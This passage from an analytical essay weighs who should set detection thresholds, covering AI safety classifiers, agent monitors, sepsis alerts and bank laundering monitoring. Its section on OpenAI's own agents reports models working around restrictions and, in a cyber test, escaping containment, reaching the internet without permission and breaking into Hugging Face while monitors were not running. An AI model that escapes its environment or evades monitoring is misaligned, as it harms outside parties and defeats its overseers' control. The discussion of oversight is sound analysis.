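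The newer system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The term normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, including any flagged correctly. The difference barely affects the false-positive rate, because true cases are rare, but it leaves precision unknown. The system flags 500 queries per million, so if 10 per million were true cases, as in the chatbot example, at most 2% of the alerts would be true.

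Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the previous generation and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic. From that rate, the drop to 0.05% is about 32%.

Neither generation came with a cost ratio. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two systems with that setting later refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A developer can find and correct for such a gap, but a customer who has only the WildChat figure cannot. The 0.1% setting is still a cap on false alerts, though, and nobody can work out the cost ratio it implies without knowing the base rate.

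Kramár and colleagues publish the weights they used to set their threshold. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alerts in ordinary traffic, 5 for missed cases and 2 for false alerts on harmless security questions. The data they used to choose it contained only the first two kinds of error, so the weight of 2 had no effect on the choice.

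These weights seem to treat a false alert as ten times as bad as a missed case, but they apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber true cases. Converting them to a cost ratio gives

R = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, R is about 10,000, so each missed case counts as much as 10,000 false alerts. At 1 in 1,000, R is about 100. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by the rarity of true cases, but they don't give a base rate.

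They first gave missed cases a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The table shows the effect on the probe design they selected.

| | Weight of 1 on missed cases | Weight of 5 on missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| R at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 | About 2,000 | About 10,000 |
| False alerts, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alerts, harmless short security questions | 2.01% | 6.71% |
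| Missed cases, short prompts | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed cases, multi-turn conversations | 39.38% | 26.25% |

The change roughly halved the misses in short prompts and more than tripled the false alerts, so neither column is obviously right. The research team made the change without asking the people affected by either kind of error. The team's findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini, though Gemini may not use these weights.

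Anthropic has published less about Fable 5. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports that Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would contain at least one. An Anthropic help page names the categories in which its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but gives no rates.

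### Objections and replies

An average over all customers can hide large differences between them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system, reports false alerts on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and on 26% of those in GPQA, a harder one. A company that teaches school chemistry would therefore see far fewer false alerts than one that does chemical research, even with the same threshold. In the Gemini study, harmless security questions raised almost ten times as many false alerts as ordinary prompts, which the researchers considered acceptable but a security firm might not.

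Fable 5 shows the same pattern. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate on a test of AI agents of 22.8% when Fable 5 handled the task itself, 17.6% when its safeguards diverted the task to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a plain average across all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes complaints of fallbacks on a user's first message, and cites a report about the fallback from a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, a public-health institute. Weapons misuse is probably far rarer at such an institute than among the general public, so an alert there should require stronger evidence.

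Developers may reply that they can fix much of this themselves. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alerts on chemistry questions while stopping the same share of misuse. A developer can also reduce the harm a false alert does. A user loses less by getting an answer from Opus 4.8 than by getting a refusal, which justifies a lower threshold. Developers can also vary access by customer, as OpenAI did when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get access to advanced cybersecurity work first. These replies have merit, but each depends on the developer learning something about its customers that the customers already know.

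Developers also have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Cunningham and colleagues write that refusals and computing costs made the first system less viable to deploy. Customers who meet false alerts can switch to a competitor, while victims of a missed case may never have been customers. The usual reply is that a disaster traced to its model would cost a developer far more than annoying some users would, and Anthropic did launch Fable 5 with safeguards it knew would annoy people. But that incentive is weaker for harms that nobody can trace to a particular chatbot. Anthropic can also pass on part of the cost of false alerts, since it bills customers for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including those its biology classifier stops. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only where false positives are rarest.

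The third objection is that the developer judges its own product. This is only partly true of Anthropic, which thanks the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies for probing versions of its system. *BioFirewall* also shows that outsiders can measure refusals without permission. But The Batch points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score from one week may not describe the product the next.

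### Alerts on a company's own agents

A company that monitors its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) has no separate deployer to disagree with it. It builds the detector, sets the threshold, reviews the alerts and owns the work that an alert would interrupt.

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee using the model, who decides whether the alert is false. That employee usually wants the task finished, which makes them a doubtful choice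 of reviewer.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and that those they missed were "all judged to be low-severity". One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Another reader might have graded that differently. OpenAI called the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. The post gives no threshold, false-positive rate or sensitivity, so nobody outside OpenAI can check its assurance that the tuning did not weaken the safeguards.

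OpenAI's August 2026 technical report covers a more serious failure. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had security tools watching its research network and monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it used the monitors mainly on internal coding. The monitors' alert threshold made no difference because, as OpenAI admitted, they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" (quoted by Not For Private Gain, 2026, a group critical of the company's restructuring).

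OpenAI had several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff responded to another alert by taking a compromised internal service offline, and they resumed cyber tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, eight weeks after the first sighting and 23 days after the June alert.

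The June alert was correct, so the tool's threshold was low enough to catch the problem, but the responders' bar for acting was too high. The episode also weakens the argument from the developer's superior knowledge, because some people at OpenAI had known about the message board since May, but according to the report, its existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response in early July.

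OpenAI has since changed that bar. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This policy treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable if a pause delays research by a few hours and a miss could mean another break-in.

The company also says that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but a monitor that flagged every run would have done so too. The claim would mean more if OpenAI reported how often the monitors flag harmless runs.

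A defender of developer control could answer that no outsider would have set these monitors better. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs of its models, and an outside body would first have to ask for them. I accept this as a reason to have OpenAI build the detectors and estimate their error rates. But OpenAI is in the same position here as a careless customer. A false alert delays its own research, while the missed case let agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. If customers should not be free to turn down detection when outsiders bear the harm, neither should a developer running its own agents.

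Outsiders had little chance to object in advance. The report gives no alert levels for the monitors, and OpenAI is still developing the severity levels that will trigger escalation. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee this work, but Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the agents' behaviour only after the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally.

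## The case for the deployer

A business that uses a chatbot may see one dangerous request in five years, and strangers suffer if the system misses it. A hospital that screens its patients for sepsis is in almost the opposite position. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that occurs in a few percent of hospital stays, so a large hospital may treat thousands of cases a year. Both kinds of error also fall mainly on people in its care. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed may die on the ward, and a false alert takes a nurse away from another patient. (Police forces and schools are deployers too, but their errors fall less evenly.)

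The expected-cost rule needs a probability for each case and a cost ratio. The developer may be best placed to supply the probabilities. The case for the deployer is that the cost ratio depends on local facts, such as who receives the alert, how busy they are and what they would have noticed without it. A hospital can also check the developer's probabilities against its own patients.

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, accepts much of this argument. Hundreds of US hospitals use its sepsis model, which gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. After researchers criticised the model in 2021, Epic replied that "each health system needs to set thresholds" that balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

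### Sepsis alerts at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) criticized Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a value within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%.

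These figures make the alerts look more useful than they were. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught. There were about 7 false alerts for each case caught, but about 33 for each of those 183. The higher figure matters more for the threshold, because an alert can do little for a patient who is already on antibiotics. That figure also depends on how quickly doctors at the hospital recognise sepsis, which Epic can't determine from its model's scores. A hospital with slower doctors would gain more from the same alerts.

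Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses should have a higher one. This is a good argument for letting hospitals choose, since a false alert is less of a burden to a team whose job is to investigate alerts. But it is a weak defence of the model, because a higher threshold would have spared staff some false alerts without catching any of the 67% of cases the model missed.

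The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a case of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63 (0.5 is no better than chance). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to a health system or its patients. A hospital that sets its own threshold therefore also has to decide what it wants to detect.

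### The same threshold in other places

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same threshold of 6, which Epic recommended, in two county emergency departments. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of encounters, compared with 18% of stays at Michigan. Part of the gap is probably due to emergency patients who are well enough to go home. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a precision of 7.6%. Even a correct alert is of little use if it comes no earlier than the illness, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

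*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The clearest example is an index that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. At a threshold of 45, its sensitivity was 63% and its false-positive rate was 30% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 2% among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern US. Patel and colleagues conclude that each institution should set its threshold by net benefit for its own use instead of following Epic's general guidelines.

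They also cite two evaluations of the sepsis model as evidence that sites differ. At a threshold of 6, precision was 12% in one and 8% in the other, but both evaluations took place at the University of Michigan. The difference must come from something else, such as the period, the mix of patients or the definition of sepsis, so even a single hospital can't assume that a threshold will perform as it did last year.

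The model can also work better at some hospitals than at others, whatever the threshold. Researchers who studied its first version at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters, found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Where the AUC was 0.54, no threshold would have made the alerts much more useful, and the right local decision was to leave them off.

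### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The second version beat the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites on equal terms, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

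| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the new version. At 25, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would catch more than 60% but get additional false alerts. Tuning makes this problem worse because once each hospital has its own version of the model, a score of 25 no longer means the same thing everywhere, and Epic has no common scale for setting a threshold.

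The base rate explains only part of the pattern. The model was half as precise at Michigan as at Emory, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan, because its false-positive rate was almost three times as high. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that begin before a patient arrives, and that patients at Michigan and Oregon had more complicated illnesses. Nobody could have calculated the model's precision at Michigan from Michigan's base rate and another hospital's error rates.

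Two further evaluations ran the new version without showing staff any alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied the untuned model to 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. With each patient counted once, a threshold of 25 caught 62% of cases with a precision of 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

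*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals that had tuned the model. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false positives was 9. At that threshold, the model caught 82% of cases with a precision of 11.4%, and would have flagged about a fifth of all encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best threshold by the same measure was 18.

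The formula behind those two thresholds, like the weights in the Gemini study, contains an implicit cost ratio. If it gives equal weight to the two error rates, it treats a missed case as about 33 times as bad as a false alert across all encounters, where 2.9% involve sepsis, but only 9 times as bad among emergency admissions, where 10% do. There may be good reasons to value a missed case differently in the two groups, but the formula doesn't take them into account. A hospital could therefore do all its own statistics and still let the software's formula determine how much worse a missed case is than a false alert.

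There is much less evidence on whether sepsis alerts help patients than on their error rates. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study suggesting that Epic's model may have improved outcomes, in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44%. They warn of a high potential for bias, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and staff may have started to notice milder cases. The evaluations show that hospitals need different thresholds, but not that patients did better where a hospital chose its own.

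### Staff time and muting

Besides setting the threshold, hospitals decide whether an alert interrupts a doctor or adds a name to a list, and how long to mute it after it sounds. Wong and colleagues estimated that muting repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, though precision would stay low. But Tuttle and colleagues found that eight hours of muting cut the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think that in patients who later developed sepsis, early false alerts started the muting, which then silenced alerts that would have been useful. Their paper is a preprint about the untuned model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals.

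If muting does hide true cases, a hospital with a low threshold and a long muting period could miss patients it would have caught at the right moment with a slightly higher threshold. The earlier point that lowering a threshold never removes an alert holds only if one alert doesn't mute later ones. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to set the muting period too, or at least know it, and a developer who sends the same software to hundreds of hospitals does neither.

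### Who may change a hospital alarm

US hospitals already have a rule about who is responsible for alarm thresholds, although it deals with older technology. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced it because of deaths linked to alarms on equipment such as heart monitors and ventilators. In some units, these devices produce several hundred alarm signals per patient per day, and staff may respond by turning down the volume, switching alarms off or moving their limits outside safe values. The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) lists 98 alarm events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 in which the patient died. In a survey, 70% of respondents believed that their hospital managed alarms effectively, but fewer than half had an organisation-wide process for doing so. Walsh's *Joint Commission issues alert for medical device alarms* gives one cause of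 needless alarms as default settings that nobody adjusts to suit the patients.

The current rule took effect in January 2026 as part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). Hospitals must identify their most important alarms and keep a written policy that covers appropriate settings, when staff may change or disable an alarm, and who in the organisation has the authority to set, change or switch off its limits. The 2013 version required the policy to cover the same items. According to the Joint Commission (2025), the new goals replace its National Patient Safety Goals and gather requirements that go beyond regulation, so hospitals owe this duty to their accreditor.

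When a policy names an owner, an investigator can find out who had the power to change a limit, and a tired nurse no longer has informal permission to widen it at night. But a hospital could meet this part of the rule with a policy that names a head nurse and keeps the manufacturer's settings. Nobody has to record a base rate, a count of missed cases or a cost ratio, and only the phrase "clinically appropriate settings" limits the choice of value.

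The rule probably doesn't cover sepsis alerts. In 2013, the Joint Commission said the rule generally excluded alerts from computerised ordering and other information technology. A separate goal requires written criteria for early signs that a patient is deteriorating and for the staff response, but it doesn't assign authority over a software threshold. A hospital may therefore have to name who can change the limits on a heart monitor, but not who can change a score threshold covering every adult patient.

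Some commercial software has the same gap. DataRobot sells tools for running and monitoring AI models, and its manual page *Set up custom metrics monitoring* explains how to set the thresholds at which a model counts as "At Risk" or "Failing". Only a deployment's "Owners" can change them. "Users" can choose which notifications they get, and "Consumers" can change neither. The instruction for setting a threshold is to "enter a numeric value", with an example about the return on an advertising campaign but no advice on how to choose the value. These thresholds apply to a model's overall performance and not to individual cases, but here too the developer controls who can set the threshold and leaves the customer to work out what it should be.

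### Defaults and missing expertise

A default threshold lets everyone avoid a decision that a blank field would force someone to make. Even researchers tend to stay close to the vendor's figure. The Michigan team used a value within Epic's range, Ostermayer and colleagues used the recommended 6, and Tuttle and colleagues used the recommended 25. They had good reason to, since they wanted to test the product as hospitals were likely to run it. But a hospital with no research staff has even less reason to depart from the recommendation.

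Defaults also make it less clear who is responsible for a threshold. When the Michigan results came out, Epic attributed the low threshold to the researchers, although it was within the range Epic recommended. A developer can thus influence most of its customers' choices of threshold while accurately saying that each customer chose its own.

The usual remedy is to treat the default as a starting point and test it locally. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals, at a minimum, to run a model silently before they use it on patients. This need not require much expertise at first. With a few weeks of silent scores, a hospital can count how many alerts each shift would receive at a threshold of 15, 25 or 35, without deciding which patients had sepsis. Estimating sensitivity is harder, because someone must identify the true cases, including those that raised no alert.

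Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them. Epic told them in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version of its tool in live care, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Some of those still using the old version may have checked it and found that it worked for them, but it is unlikely that all did. This is probably the best evidence against leaving the decision to deployers, because it concerns how they use that authority in practice.

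However, hospitals can hire or borrow expertise without giving up the decision. A statistician at Epic or a university could tell a hospital that a lower threshold would catch 20 more cases a year but produce 600 more false alerts. The hospital would still decide whether its nurses can absorb the extra alerts and whether catching each extra case is worth 30 false ones. A lack of statisticians is a stronger reason to get help with the estimates than to let someone else choose the threshold.

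### Hospitals with few cases

Small hospitals can have too few cases to choose a threshold from their own data, and hiring a statistician can't solve that. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural ones. Dutta and colleagues counted 102 sepsis cases there among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, or 19 under a stricter definition. If a threshold caught 60% of 102 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. With 19 cases, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%, which is too wide to choose between two settings. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning the model, which would take the two hospitals together about 17 months.

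Small hospitals can still measure their false-positive rates, which is half of what they need. More than 11,000 of those encounters did not involve sepsis, enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A small hospital could take its sensitivity from a larger group of hospitals, measure its own false-positive rate, and combine the two with its own base rate. Mass General Brigham's hospitals already share a model trained on about 250,000 encounters from across the group, and its AUC was about the same at the small hospitals (0.89) as at the academic ones (0.88).

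Borrowing works only if sepsis looks similar in both places, and the nine-hospital study of the first version suggests it may not. An independent rural hospital also has no group to borrow from unless Epic or someone else pools the data. A regional or national default may serve such a hospital better than a local estimate based on a few dozen cases, as long as the hospital can still raise the threshold when its staff can't keep up.

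### Unequal treatment

If each hospital sets its own threshold, a patient who would trigger an alert in Oregon might not trigger one at Emory. This seems unfair, just as it seems unfair that the same stool test result can lead to further tests in Scotland but not yet in parts of England. The comparison is weaker for locally tuned models, because their scores don't share a common scale, as micrograms of haemoglobin do. Two patients with a score of 30 at different hospitals may have quite different chances of sepsis, in which case alerting at the same level of risk would require different thresholds.

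Even within one health system, a single threshold produces very different error rates for patients of different ages. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest adults, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. In patients over 69, it caught 67%, with a false-positive rate of 32%. Older patients without sepsis were therefore about 40 times as likely to trigger a false alert, while the youngest adults with sepsis were about twice as likely to be missed. A rule that fixed the threshold nationally would leave this inequality in place.

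The objection has more force when patients at two hospitals have the same probability of sepsis, but one hospital sets a higher threshold because it has fewer nurses. Its patients are then less likely to be checked. Lowering the threshold without adding nurses wouldn't help them, because nobody would be free to answer the extra alerts. If the hospital records both the threshold it uses and the one it would choose with enough nurses, its managers can see how many detectable cases it misses because of the shortage.

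## The case for a separate oversight function

Left to themselves, a bank and the supplier of its monitoring software have little reason to count the harm to strangers when they miss a money launderer. A hospital that misses a case of sepsis harms its own patient, but the victims of the fraud or drug trafficking behind laundered money are usually people the bank doesn't deal with, and the launderer may be a profitable customer. A false alert takes up an analyst's time and may lead the bank to hold up an innocent customer's payment or close their account. The supplier suffers little from either error.

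A body with no stake in the outcome could give full weight to both missed launderers and false alerts. It could hold every bank to one standard, so launderers couldn't move to the bank with the loosest threshold. It could also require banks to collect evidence they have no commercial reason to collect, such as an estimate of how many launderers they miss. If the body is public, a legislature or court can make it explain its choices.

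Overseers differ in what they can do about a threshold. An internal risk office with a veto works beside the people who run the detector and can act within a day, but the same company pays both. An outside auditor can compare several companies, but it usually reports on a threshold without the power to change it. A regulator can set the threshold by law or, more often, require each company to document its own and defend it. Bank monitoring for money laundering is the main precedent because it has used versions of all three and resembles chatbot monitoring. Software searches a huge stream of mostly innocent payments, and staff review what it flags.

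### New York's rule for banks

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually called Part 504, took effect in January 2017. It covers banks, check cashers and money transmitters (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements*, 2016). The department had investigated several institutions and, according to WilmerHale (2016), blamed the shortcomings it found on "a lack of robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels".

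Part 504 leaves the thresholds to the banks. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) describes what a bank must do to defend them. The bank must document its detection scenarios (the patterns its software looks for) and the assumptions and thresholds behind them, keep checking whether those thresholds are still relevant, and record who decides which alerts lead to a report. It must also test the system before and after it goes live, and validate any models. By 15 April each year, the board or senior officers must certify that the whole programme complies, and the bank must keep the supporting records for five years.

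The department softened its first draft after the industry commented on it. The table shows the changes that matter most for thresholds.

| | Draft, December 2015 | Final rule, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the programme because staff can't review all the alerts | Forbidden | No ban, but banks must document any area that needs material improvement and their plans to fix it |
| Who certifies | The chief compliance officer or equivalent | The board or senior officers |
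| Incorrect or false certification | Possible criminal penalties for the person who signed | No specific penalty, but the department keeps its powers under other laws |

Under the draft, a bank with more alerts than its staff could review would have had to hire more analysts instead of raising its threshold. The final rule still requires banks to fund the programme and staff it with qualified people, so an examiner can object if a bank underfunds or understaffs its review team.

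But under the draft ban, a bank would have needed a good reason to raise a threshold but not to lower one. The final text is also one-sided. It requires thresholds "designed to detect potential money laundering" but does not mention customers whom the software wrongly flags, and it does not require a base rate, a precision or a cost ratio. A regulator with no stake in either error could weigh both, but New York wrote a rule almost entirely about missed cases.

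### Independent validation after SR 11-7

Federal regulators have put more weight on the internal risk office. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use. The guidance called for people who had neither developed nor used a model to validate it by checking that it worked as intended and finding its limits (OCC, 2011).

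On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement that had applied SR 11-7 to anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An office with all of these qualities would come close to having a veto over a bad threshold.

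Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank solely for ignoring this advice, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also hold that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the organisation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the new approach as more explicitly risk-based and "non-prescriptive".

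The new definition of a model matters even more for alerts because it leaves out fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain amount might fall outside the guidance, even if it produces thousands of alerts. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new, though the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Part 504 still requires validation in New York, but the federal guidance that might be cited as a precedent for overseeing chatbots is now only advisory.

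### Useless alerts and fear of fines

The Bank Policy Institute (2018), a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. If each report came from one alert, 96% of the alerts led to no report. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held across the group, law enforcement followed up on about 1 alert in 600.

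The trade group wants lighter rules, and a report can help an investigator who never calls the bank. Several alerts can also contribute to one report, so the share of useful alerts may be higher than 4%. These figures don't measure how much laundering the banks missed. Estimating that would require checking payments that raised no alert, which a later section discusses. The survey also covers the first year of Part 504, so it can't show whether the rule improved the alerts.

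The thresholds may not be too low, even with a 96% failure rate. If a filed report counts as a catch, the banks get about 24 false alerts per catch, which could be worthwhile if R is much higher than 24. As in the choice between settings A and B, whether the thresholds are too low depends on the marginal alerts, and the survey gives only the average for all alerts.

However, there is good reason to suspect that banks flag too many payments. Suppose each missed launderer does $20,000 of harm to the public, and each false alert costs the bank $40 in staff time and the customer $10 in inconvenience. R, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alert, is then 400, and the bank should review payments with more than about a 0.25% chance of being laundering. A bank that faced no penalties would count only its own $40 and review nothing. But if it expects a 10% chance of a $1 million fine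 for each launderer it misses, it acts as if R were 2,500 and reviews payments with as little as a 0.04% chance of being laundering. Penalties meant to protect the public would then produce many alerts of little value.

In this example, a fine of $160,000 would lead the bank to the right threshold. No regulator knows these numbers well enough to set fines so exactly, so it makes more sense to penalise a bank for failing to justify its threshold than for each case it misses. Part 504 is closer to the first approach, because it requires a programme to be reasonably designed to find laundering, not to find all of it. But a bank that raises its threshold for good reasons may later have to defend the decision to an examiner who already knows about the launderer it let through. KPMG (2017) warned that certifying based on a faulty system or incomplete data exposes the board or senior officer to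 significant risk, so whoever certifies will probably accept many useless alerts to avoid one embarrassing miss.

### A cut-off fixed by the government

Federal workplace drug testing is one of the few areas where a US regulator set the cutoff itself. Until 1998, laboratories treated urine with 300 nanograms of opiates per millilitre as positive on the initial test. An employee could reach that level by eating poppy seeds or taking prescribed codeine. The laboratory had measured the drug correctly, but the employee had not used drugs illegally, and a doctor had to clear each such person individually.

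The health department proposed a cut-off of 2,000 in November 1995. It also proposed a test for a substance that the body produces only from heroin (Federal Register, 1997). The final amendment, posted by SAMHSA, the agency responsible for the guidelines, raises the cut-off for the initial test from 300 to 2,000.

The higher cut-off spares most poppy-seed eaters, but it also misses people whose level falls between 300 and 2,000 because they took heroin a day or two earlier. The heroin test cannot catch them if laboratories run it only on specimens over the higher cut-off. Showing that the change was a good one would therefore require both a fall in positive results and an estimate of how many heroin users the tests now miss.

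A single cut-off is practical for urine tests because a nanogram is the same amount in every laboratory. Federal agencies test about 275,000 urine specimens a year (Federal Register, 2023), and an employee gets the same treatment at any agency. AI scores usually have no common unit, as the tuned versions of Epic's sepsis model showed. A regulator that wanted to fix a number for chatbots would need one that means the same thing across detectors, such as the lowest probability at which a company must review a conversation. It would then have to check that each company's scores were calibrated.

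### Publishing errors under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms set their own thresholds but requires them to publish information about their mistakes. Under Article 15, platforms that moderate content automatically must report at least once a year on their systems' accuracy and "possible rate of error", though small companies are exempt. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by EU language. This breakdown is valuable because a detector that works well in English but badly in Estonian could still have a good average.

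These articles don't require a platform to publish its threshold, base rate or cost ratio, and an error rate on its own can mislead. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and a fifth of those wrongful removals are overturned on appeal. If the platform counted only successful appeals, it would report an error rate of 2%, when the real rate was 10%. It would also have no figure for harmful posts that it never flagged. An overseer needs to define the error rate before it can compare platforms, and it needs a separate figure for missed cases.

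### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

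The OpenAI agreements concern alert thresholds only indirectly. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for bad behaviour, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Apollo will study whether a model could work against its developers undetected by the safeguards, and will get access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Both studies could find cases the monitors missed, which OpenAI would need to estimate the monitors' sensitivity. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader test of the monitors, but not on its scope.

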